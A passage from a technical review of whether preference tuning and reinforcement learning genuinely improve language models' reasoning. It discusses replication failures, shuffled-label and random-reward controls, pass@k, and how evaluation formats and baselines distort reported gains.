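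Their own table allows a rough check, because RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO also have an imitation term. On the two Llama models, the four methods with the term changed the GSM8K score by between -4.1 and +3.7 points, while the five without it lowered the score by 7 to 25 points. This clear pattern does not hold on the fine-tuned Mistral model, where RRHF lowered the score from 28.1 to 4.8 despite having the term, and KTO raised it by ten points without the term. On Mistral Instruct, all nine methods lowered the score slightly, and the term made no obvious difference.

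### A repeat with the opposite result

*LSC-DPO* (2026) proposes a way to adjust DPO's $\beta$ during training, and its appendix contains something close to a replication. It follows the recipe of Meng and colleagues for Llama 3 8B, with the same chats for supervised fine-tuning, the same preference data and the same common training settings. Eight tuning methods appear in both studies. Their effects on GSM8K, in points, were:

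| Method | Imitation term | Meng and colleagues | *LSC-DPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | −7.7 | +5.8 |
| IPO | no | −23.7 | +5.2 |
| KTO | no | −7.4 | +4.2 |
| SimPO | no | −14.8 | +3.3 |
| R-DPO | no | −7.1 | −9.6 |
| CPO | yes | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | +2.5 | −2.7 |
| ORPO | yes | +3.7 | −4.9 |

Seven of the eight methods had opposite effects in the two studies. The results do not support the explanation based on imitation either, since in the newer study all three methods with an imitation term lost points and four of the five without one gained.

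The starting models weren't identical, with one scoring 46.3 on GSM8K and the other 49.2. But *LSC-DPO* reports in its appendix that the models released by Meng and colleagues gave "highly similar results" under the newer study's procedure, which suggests that the main difference lies in the testing. If that includes GSM8K, the same DPO model could show a loss of eight points or a gain of six depending on how it was tested. The appendix gives no scores for this check, so the point isn't settled, but prompt format is an obvious possible cause.

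Changing how a skill is measured can also reverse a gain, even when tuning targeted that skill. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests on which a strong language model judges the answers. Meng and colleagues reported a score of 3.3 for their Llama SFT model, using a judge that OpenAI has since retired. When *LSC-DPO* re-tested their released Llama models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the SFT model scored 26.4, higher than all eight preference-tuned models, including DPO at 16.3.

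Other results held up better in the newer study, which tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B with 11 methods each. MMLU stayed within one point of the starting score in all 22 runs. TruthfulQA rose in 20 of them, but this is less informative because the preference data again came from UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, nine of the 11 Qwen runs improved, each by less than three points, while ORPO lowered the score from 82.2 to 67.5.

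### Fourteen sets of preferences

Ivison and colleagues kept the model and the method fixed and varied the data. They ran DPO on Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, with 14 sets of preferences from people, websites and language models. The scores are averages over one or two tests for each skill:

| Skill | Before | Lowest after | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
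| Factuality (MMLU) | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Reasoning (GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard) | 47.8 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval+, MBPP+) | 45.1 | 37.7 | 46.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 56.6 | 54.7 | 69.3 |

Factuality scores never changed by as much as a point, which is strong evidence that DPO on ordinary preference data adds little of the knowledge that MMLU tests. Reasoning scores rose with seven datasets, fell with six and stayed level with one. Coding scores rose with seven and fell with seven. The use of DPO alone therefore did not predict whether either skill would improve or decline.

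The result is also hard to predict from a description of the data. PRM800k, which consists of mathematics, raised the reasoning score from 47.8 to 49.7. Two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, raised it slightly more, to 50.2 and 50.4. Those two sets came from the same site in successive years, but they gave coding scores of 45.9 and 37.7.

The number of pairs can also affect scores. With 500,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, truthfulness reached 67.4. When Ivison and colleagues used only 60,908 of them, it was 56.2, slightly below the starting score. Cutting Anthropic's HH-RLHF data from 158,530 pairs to 60,908 caused a smaller drop, from 65.6 to 60.0. The same reduction in Nectar, a set of 180,099 comparisons made by a language model, left truthfulness almost unchanged but lowered the coding score from 43.2 to 39.0. A claim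 that StackExchange preferences improve truthfulness is therefore incomplete without the number of pairs used.

Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with RLHF using PPO on these smaller sets. Averaged over five datasets, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning and 2.9 higher on coding, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. With the Nectar data, DPO lowered the reasoning score from 47.8 to 45.8, while PPO raised it to 51.2.

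In PPO, results also vary with the reward model. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, both trained on UltraFeedback, raised the tuned model's GSM8K score from 53.0 to 58.0 and made little difference on most other tests. This could be transfer, since the larger reward model may simply recognize correct working in UltraFeedback's mathematics prompts. But when Ivison and colleagues gave the larger reward model more mathematics, by training it on a mixture that included PRM800k, the tuned model scored only 51.5.

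### Reasoning models

The best recent evidence for a gain in mathematics comes from models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The DPO training signal for these models is noisy because training has to use one sampled chain for each answer, and chains vary widely. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, proposed BVPO, which takes a weighted average of two DPO losses, one computed with the chain and one with the chain left empty.

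They tested it on three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family that had learned to reason from worked examples and had not been through RLHF. Each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst by looking only at the final answer, not at the working. The average scores on six mathematics tests, from MATH-500 to two years of the AIME competition, were:

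| Starting model | Before | SimPO | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.7 | 45.9 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.5 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

Eight of the nine averages rose, as did 43 of the 54 individual scores behind them. The AIME and AMC competitions have few questions, so Zhu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each. The widespread gains and repeated attempts make the results more convincing than one large gain on one test. However, the headline gain of 4.0 points was for the smallest model, and BVPO improved the other two by 1.8 and 1.4 points.

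UltraFeedback contains prompts on mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as general conversation, so Zhu and colleagues overstate the case for transfer when they describe the training data as exclusively general conversation. Their theory also doesn't explain the gains in mathematics. They prove that mixing the two losses can make each training step follow the preference objective more accurately, but mathematics enters that objective only through the prompts and the reward model.

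The result is puzzling because Meng and colleagues trained their Instruct models in a very similar way, yet GSM8K scores fell in all 18 of those runs. In both studies, the models wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and an automatic ranker chose the pairs. Preference tuning may be less likely to disrupt a model that has a firm habit of working through problems, but the studies also used different rankers and tests, which could explain the difference.

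Other recent results are less favourable. *RoadMapper* (2026) used DPO on Qwen3-32B as part of a system that plans how to tackle research problems. The model's GSM8K score fell from 79.8 to 78.1, and its MATH-500 score fell from 88.4 to 87.8, a difference of only three questions.

*AMaPO* (2025), which presents another variant of preference tuning, reports that the tuned models became better at ranking a good answer above a bad one in mathematics and code, but that their scores on MATH dropped sharply. Ranking two finished solutions is evidently a different skill from writing one, so better ranking of mathematics answers is poor evidence that a model has become better at mathematics.

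### Lost skills and neighbouring tasks

Preference tuning can also raise a score by restoring an ability that earlier training damaged. Thede and colleagues trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data, using instruction tuning, DPO or both. When DPO followed instruction tuning, it partly recovered the abilities that had been damaged. They were better than at the checkpoint just before DPO, but still worse than in the original model.

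Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it forgot, while Bai and colleagues saw heavy losses in small models. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies hardly overlap in model size. The smallest model that Thede and colleagues used had 4 billion parameters, and all seven of their models had already been instruction-tuned when the experiment began.

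What a model learns from preferences may carry over only partly to new material, even when the task stays the same. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize informal Reddit posts, then had it summarize news articles. A language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person.

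After supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit data, the model won about 60 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 36 percent on news. Adding KTO on Reddit preferences raised these figures to 81 and 51, so roughly two thirds of the gain carried over to news. The result again depended on the method, as ORPO left the figures almost unchanged at 61 and 35, with little gain on Reddit that could carry over.

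In the same study, Karouzos and colleagues improved the news summaries more reliably by having a larger model summarize news articles and fine-tuning Llama to imitate those summaries, without any preference tuning. That version won 83 percent of its comparisons on news, far more than any version whose preferences came only from Reddit. However, training on such synthetic examples made the models' summaries of any one article much more alike.

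## Control runs that show what caused the gain

When a score rises during preference tuning, the preference labels are only one possible cause. The gain could also come from training on thousands of new answers, or from a bias in how the training algorithm changes the weights. Each possible cause needs its own control run.

### Shuffled and reversed labels

The most direct control keeps every prompt and both answers but chooses the preferred answer at random. If the preferences caused a gain in mathematics, most of that gain should disappear. If the model improves nearly as much with random labels, the transfer claim fails, because those labels carry no information about which answer is better.

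With DPO there is a mathematical reason to expect little from shuffled labels. For two answers $a$ and $b$, let $z=\beta\log\rho(a)-\beta\log\rho(b)$, which measures how far tuning has shifted the model towards $a$. When a coin decides the winner, the average loss on the pair is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-z).$$

This is smallest at $z=0$, the value at the starting checkpoint, so on average the labels pull the model back to where it began. Actual runs can still drift because each pair gets only one toss, and a model that sees the data several times can memorize the results. Methods with an imitation term also keep training the model to copy whichever answer the toss picked.

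In RLHF, the shuffled labels go to the reward model, which may by chance learn to, for example, score long answers higher. It would then push the language model towards long answers on every prompt. Averaging out such accidents requires several shuffles, each with its own reward model.

A falling loss doesn't show that a model has learned the preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, during DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The loss fell steadily, but DPO corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs the model had initially ranked wrongly, unless training continued far past the point of overfitting.

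Labels matter for the quality they target. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO runs on UltraFeedback with growing shares of flipped labels, judged against a model trained on clean labels. The win rate fell from 50.0 percent with no flips to 45.9, 41.7 and then 34.5 percent. A transfer claim would be much stronger if the mathematics score also fell as more labels were flipped. If the score stayed level while the win rate dropped, something other than the labels probably caused the mathematics gain.

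Flipping only some labels doesn't make a control, because a model can still learn when most of them are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning, cites a run in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were inverted. With clean rewards it reached 75.9.

Reversing every preference label is a harsher test. If the original preferences improved the model's math scores, training on the opposite preferences should leave the scores unchanged or lower them, so a similar rise in both runs would refute the claim. A drop in the reversed run is harder to interpret, because training a model to prefer bad answers may harm its abilities in general.

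A simple shuffle can also remove too much, including labellers' frequent preference for longer answers. If longer answers caused the gain, it would vanish in the control, and readers would wrongly credit the preferences. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) handles a similar problem by supplementing its ordinary shuffle with a stricter control that keeps the exact collection of chosen words, so word frequency can't explain the difference. A shuffle of preference pairs could likewise preserve how often the longer answer wins.

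It also helps to repeat the shuffle. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes models trained on forum answers, with more weight on the answers that people preferred. For each of four combinations of model and data, the researchers made ten controls by randomly reassigning the weights among answers to the same prompt. All 40 controls were worse at predicting human-written answers than a model trained with equal weights, and the real weights did no more harm than any control, so human preferences did not cause that side effect. The real weights did widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers more than every control, which shows that the preferences caused that change.

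### Imitation and unrelated preferences

Supervised training on only the preferred answers tests whether the comparisons add anything beyond good examples. Preference tuning should produce a clearly larger gain if the transfer claim is true. If supervised training does just as well, the model could have learned the skill from the text of the answers.

This control is easy to run badly. DPO processes two answers per prompt and usually needs a different learning rate from supervised training, so a team that tunes the settings for DPO but not for the control will make DPO look better than it is. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) avoids part of this problem by starting all its DPO runs from one checkpoint that has already trained on the answers in the preference pairs, so a later gain is unlikely to come from seeing the text for the first time. Its random control then takes two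 different correct answers to each prompt and picks the winner at random, so the choice depends on neither correctness nor preference.

Another control gives the model the same amount of preference tuning on an unrelated subject. Suppose a team says that harmlessness preferences improve arithmetic. If an equal number of pairs about recipe writing improves arithmetic as much, harmlessness isn't the reason, though preference tuning in general may still be. If the recipe pairs do nothing, something in the harmlessness data matters, which could be the labels or the answers. The earlier results from Ivison and colleagues include a rough comparison of this kind, in which general chatbot votes raised reasoning scores slightly more than an all-mathematics dataset did.

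Each control needs to match the main run and use more than one seed. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), a study of text generated from patient records, compares four ways of building preference pairs, including random pairs with a random winner. All four use the same 1,513 prompts and DPO settings, with three seeds each.

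### A worked example

Suppose a team uses a tuning method that combines DPO's comparison with an imitation term, and reports a gain of five points on GSM8K. It then runs the controls. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Training after the starting checkpoint | GSM8K (invented) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | |
| Preference tuning, real labels | 57.0 | +5.0 |
| Preference tuning, shuffled labels | 56.2 | +4.2 |
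| Preference tuning, reversed labels | 55.1 | +3.1 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | 56.5 | +4.5 |
| Preference tuning, unrelated pairs | 52.6 | +0.6 |

Training with shuffled labels reproduces 84 percent of the gain. The real labels add 0.8 points, or about ten of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, which could easily be noise. Training on unrelated pairs barely helps, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Most likely, the model learned to write out its steps by imitation, because both answers in most pairs do so. It would be fair to claim that training on these answers improved arithmetic, but not that learning human preferences did.

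If shuffled labels had given 52.4, reversed labels 50.5 and imitation 53.0, the team would have good evidence that the preferences contributed to the five-point gain. It would still have to show that the preferences didn't simply reward correct arithmetic.

### When random rewards improved mathematics

In reinforcement learning, a random reward is the counterpart of a shuffled label. The model answers the usual prompts and goes through the usual updates, but a coin toss decides which answers earn a reward. The content of the reward matters if real rewards help and random ones don't, but if random rewards produce most of the gain, that content can't be the main cause.

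The best-known example comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. They used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case. Each answer gets an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, either 0 or 1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Shao and colleagues kept everything else fixed and changed only the rule for giving rewards. The model began at 49.4 percent on MATH-500 and gained:

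| Which answers earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answers containing a box for the final result | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed little change under random rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse.

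Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code explains part of the gain. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent. Shao and colleagues got much of the improvement without training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2.

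This experiment used reinforcement learning to train mathematics directly, so it isn't an example of preference tuning or of transfer. It also left out the drift penalty that RLHF normally includes. But it shows how large a gain can appear when the training signal contains no information about the skill. The 21.4-point gain is larger than any increase among the 216 score changes from Meng and colleagues. A team that reports a gain from RLHF can't assume that its reward model caused it without running the same kind of control.

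### The dispute over the cause

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping explains how random rewards can still change what a model writes. With random rewards, the average advantage of any answer is zero, so without clipping the pushes for and against it should cancel out. GRPO and PPO limit how much each update can gain from changing the probability of a token, and in this experiment the limit was 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. Over many updates, the model should therefore drift towards what it already tends to write. In their runs, random rewards gave no robust gain with clipping switched off, although some individual seeds improved a lot. This mechanism could apply to RLHF with PPO but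 not to DPO, which has no such clipping.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found nearly the reverse. Their runs without clipping often improved, and those with clipping sometimes got worse. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected about one token in a thousand. But a large signal that averages to zero can matter less in the long run than a small one that always points the same way, so the conflicting runs are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation than this calculation is. The February 2026 revision of the paper by Shao and colleagues still gives clipping as the main explanation.

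Memorized answers are another possible cause. Qwen models had probably already seen much of MATH-500, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch them from reasoning to recalling stored answers. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that the gains from random and incorrect rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' release. But the gains may also have vanished because the questions were too hard or too unfamiliar.

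Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested the idea on questions that showed no sign of contamination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with correct and random rewards:

| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
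| Qwen, BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

KOR-Bench Operation defines new mathematical operations and asks the model to apply them, and SynLogic contains logic puzzles. On Operation, random rewards helped both models even though neither seems to have memorized the questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how strong the model already is at a task. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but Qwen's gain on SynLogic is hard to reconcile with it, because they class Qwen as weak on those puzzles.

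Chen and colleagues also favour the strength of the starting model as the explanation. They found that random rewards improved a strong Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less. They calculate how much encouragement correct answers lose on average when random rewards replace accurate ones. If $n$ of 16 answers are correct, the loss is $n(16-n)/16$, which is 4 for a model that gets half of them right and 1.75 for one that gets 14 right. But a model that gets two right also loses 1.75. The average encouragement for correct answers under random rewards is also zero at every level of accuracy, so the formula can explain why a strong model loses less but not why it improves.

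The most informative experiment so far is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, October 2026). They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, after training on more carefully selected text. They trained each checkpoint 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 respectively. The quality of the answers can't explain the differences between the checkpoints, since both saw the same ones. Memorized answers are also an unlikely cause, because the test problems were synthetic arithmetic.

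In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a later checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. When the questions came with an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23 percent. Apparently the instruction brought out a way of working that random rewards could strengthen, though Mao and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

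They also prove that random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct, provided that correctness plays no part in any other training decision. If a team trains eight models on random rewards and keeps the one with the best test score, that selection uses information about the right answers, so the average over all runs is the fairer measure. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints had average gains above ten points. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of the 26.8-point gain.

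The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The mathematics prompts improved its scores, while the chat prompts barely changed its score on MATH and lowered its score on AMC, a mathematics competition. With OLMo 3, even the mathematics prompts cut the GSM8K score from 86 to about 32 percent. The two sets differ in size as well as subject, so repetition of the smaller set may explain part of the difference between them. Still, preference data usually resemble the chat prompts, so random rewards are less likely to produce a large gain in ordinary RLHF.

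The effect thus doesn't require memorization, although memorization may have contributed to the original result on MATH-500. The role of clipping remains contested, and a model's current accuracy is too crude to predict how random rewards will affect it. Some of the apparent gain may not come from training, since Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers underestimated the accuracy of the untrained models.

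### Repeated sampling and pass@k

Controls show which ingredient caused a gain, but not whether the model acquired a new skill or only uses an old one more often. Repeated sampling can help with that. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Testers collect $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

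averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong.

If a model solves a problem in 2 of 100 attempts before tuning and 60 of 100 after, its pass@1 on that problem rises from 2 to 60 percent. But 50 attempts drawn at random from the original model's 100 have a 75 percent chance of including a success, and with all 100, both models have solved the problem. If the two models' pass@$k$ scores on a whole benchmark converge like this as $k$ grows, tuning mainly made existing solutions more likely. If the tuned model stays ahead at large $k$, especially by solving problems that the starting checkpoint never does, it may have learned something new. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes earlier findings that reinforcement learning on mathematics largely reweights existing solutions, and that the tuned model can solve fewer problems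 than the original when both get many attempts.

A model that fails 100 times may still be able to produce a correct answer, because its true success rate could be as high as 3 percent. A large $k$ also rewards guessing, most obviously on multiple-choice tests. Ten blind guesses among four options include the correct one 94 percent of the time, so pass@k is nearly useless for MMLU. It works best on tasks such as programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes the tests. Results also depend on the sampling settings, because a tuned model often gives less varied answers and so benefits less from extra attempts, so it mattered that Bai and colleagues chose the best settings for each model separately in their coding experiment.

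A more basic difficulty is deciding whether a model has gained a capability when it becomes more reliable at a problem it could already sometimes solve. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved in about 4 percent of attempts. Rewarding only correct final answers raised the success rate to 10 percent. Adding partial credit for five intermediate results, graded by a language model, raised it to 92 percent. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour. But the original model could already solve the problem by pass@128, since 128 attempts at 4 percent almost always include a success. The improvement still matters to anyone who uses the model. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, until that answer never appeared in their samples, neither kind of reward brought it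 back.

Reporting the whole curve, with the shuffled-label control as well as the starting checkpoint, is therefore better than declaring a skill new or old at one value of $k$. If the control's curve rises in the same way, the preferences aren't responsible for the change, whether it is elicitation or learning. Mao and colleagues leave pass@k measurements of their random-reward models to future work, so it isn't yet clear how much of those gains is elicitation.

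### Replication on a second model family

If Shao and colleagues had tested only Qwen2.5-Math, they could have wrongly concluded that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning in language models generally. Agreement between two sizes from the same family is weak evidence of replication. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math learned from the same pretraining data and shared the habit of writing code. The researchers also tried two published methods that train on very little labelled data, and both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families and including spurious rewards as a control.

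This affects the best evidence for transfer in recent reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues found gains in mathematics after preference tuning on UltraFeedback, but all three of their starting models are Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One is built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improved when trained on random rewards. Their result may well be real, but checking it requires training the same models on shuffled labels and repeating the experiment on a model with different pretraining. A model's name doesn't always show whether it is different enough, since a Llama model and a Qwen model may share behaviors if both were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

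The controls have to be repeated in every model family where the main run is repeated, because shuffled labels could have no effect on Llama but a large one on Qwen. If a gain survives its controls in Qwen but doesn't appear in Llama or OLMo, the claim should be limited to Qwen. If it survives them in two unrelated families, it is much less likely to come from a quirk of one company's pretraining data.

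## Testing both models in a format that suits them

A control run can't correct for a test that puts one of the models at a disadvantage. Every score depends on how the tester asks the question and reads the reply, and preference tuning can change the score at either step without changing the skill. Giving both models the same prompt is the usual precaution, but it can still favour one of them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), for example, gave the untrained models the same prompts as the trained ones "to ensure a fair comparison", but several of the trained models had an advantage because their training had used those prompts.

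### From question to score

To test a model on a GSM8K word problem, the tester puts the problem into a template. A chat template surrounds the question with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, while a plain template might only add "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it. Preference tuning normally uses a chat template throughout, so part of a tuned model's gain under that template can come from having been trained with it.

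The tester may then put solved problems before the question to show the model how to lay out a solution and where to write the final number. If tuning has already taught those habits, the examples will help the starting checkpoint more than the tuned model.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely wrong digit. Preference tuning often makes a model's output less varied, which reduces these errors. A tuned model's lead at temperature 1 may therefore shrink at temperature 0.

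If a test cuts answers off after a fixed number of tokens, a starting checkpoint that rambles may reach the limit before it gives a result, and tuning that teaches it to stop will raise its score. Tuning can also lower the score by making answers longer, because labellers often prefer long ones. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal budgets among the reasons to doubt reported gains from RLVR. Another is that a trained model may answer confidently where it used to abstain, which can only raise its score on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

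Finally, a program has to find the answer in the model's output. On GSM8K it may search for a number after four hash signs, and on MATH-500 for an expression in a box. If the model writes the right number somewhere else, a strict program marks it wrong.

Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and count the most probable letter as its answer, instead of having it write a response. A chat model that would normally begin with "The correct answer is" may give all four letters a tiny probability. The result then depends on small differences between those probabilities, which tuning can shift without changing the answer the model would have written.

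### Readable answers and correct answers

When a program reads the answers, the score is the share of answers it can read multiplied by the accuracy among those. Suppose that before tuning the program can read 70 percent of the answers, and 60 percent of those are right. After tuning it can read 95 percent, and 58 percent of those are right:

$$0.70\times 0.60=0.42,\qquad 0.95\times 0.58\approx 0.55.$$

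On a test of 1,000 questions, the starting checkpoint gives 700 readable answers, of which 420 are right. The tuned model gives 950, of which 551 are right. The score rises by 13 points, but accuracy among the readable answers falls from 60 to 58 percent. This fall doesn't show that tuning made the model worse at arithmetic, because the two percentages cover different sets of questions. If the tuned model still gets 420 right on the original 700 questions, it gets 131 right on the other 250, or 52 percent. Its accuracy may have dropped only because the newly readable answers are to harder questions, which is plausible because long calculations are the most likely to run into the length limit.

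Without reading the remaining answers, the tester can only set bounds on each model's accuracy. The starting checkpoint's real accuracy is 42 percent if all its unreadable answers are wrong and 72 percent if they are all right. For the tuned model, the range is 55 to 60 percent. The tuning could therefore have lowered accuracy by as much as 17 points or raised it by as much as 18.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how misleading the readable answers can be. Mehta asked Microsoft's Phi-4 to answer in JSON, a strict data format, but 85 percent of its responses began with a code fence, a row of symbols that chat programs use to display code neatly. The grading program could read only 2.8 percent of the answers and marked 0.7 percent of all answers correct, so about a quarter of the readable ones were right. With the best layout for each test, Phi-4 averaged at least 76 percent.

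### How much the format matters

Older models already showed large effects of this kind. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread in accuracy was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

Mehta tested four newer models with five answer layouts on seven tests, including GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. The gap between a model's best and worst layout, averaged over the tests, was:

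| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 | 0.3 |

Across all combinations of model, test and layout, accuracy was about eight points higher for every ten-point increase in the share of readable answers. Mehta's setup probably exaggerates the gaps, because he limited every response to 24 tokens. One of the five layouts asked for reasoning before the answer, and 24 tokens leave little room for both. The most stable model was also by far the largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

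Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from crude scoring. They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six tests. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on ARC Challenge by comparing option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and a second language model judged them, its accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of models also became much more stable. On MATH, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave similarly stable scores, so a judge model isn't always necessary.

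This is a good reason to use better grading, but it doesn't support claims that rest on the cruder methods. Hua and colleagues also tested only finished chat models, and a starting checkpoint may handle unfamiliar templates less well. Better grading can't give credit for an answer the model never reached. The template can also affect results on individual questions even when the average is stable. When people checked one model's answers to 50 MATH questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 68 percent of the questions.

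### Seven papers and their baselines

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. These papers don't study preference tuning, but they make the same kind of before-and-after comparison. The analysis compares each paper's reported score for the untrained model with scores published by Qwen's developers or independent testers. Most of the papers reported a baseline that was far too low, and in "quite a few cases" the trained model scored below the published baseline.

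Four of the papers illustrate the problem. Shao and colleagues used several kinds of reward, including random ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a single mathematics problem. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for confidence, whether or not it was right. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) did the same with a different measure of confidence.

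For comparison, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, supply independent MATH-500 baselines. The GSM8K baselines come from Qwen's developers, in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and in a report on the mathematical models by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. All scores are percentages:

| Training | Model and test | Reported before | Published elsewhere | After training |
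|---|---|---|---|---|
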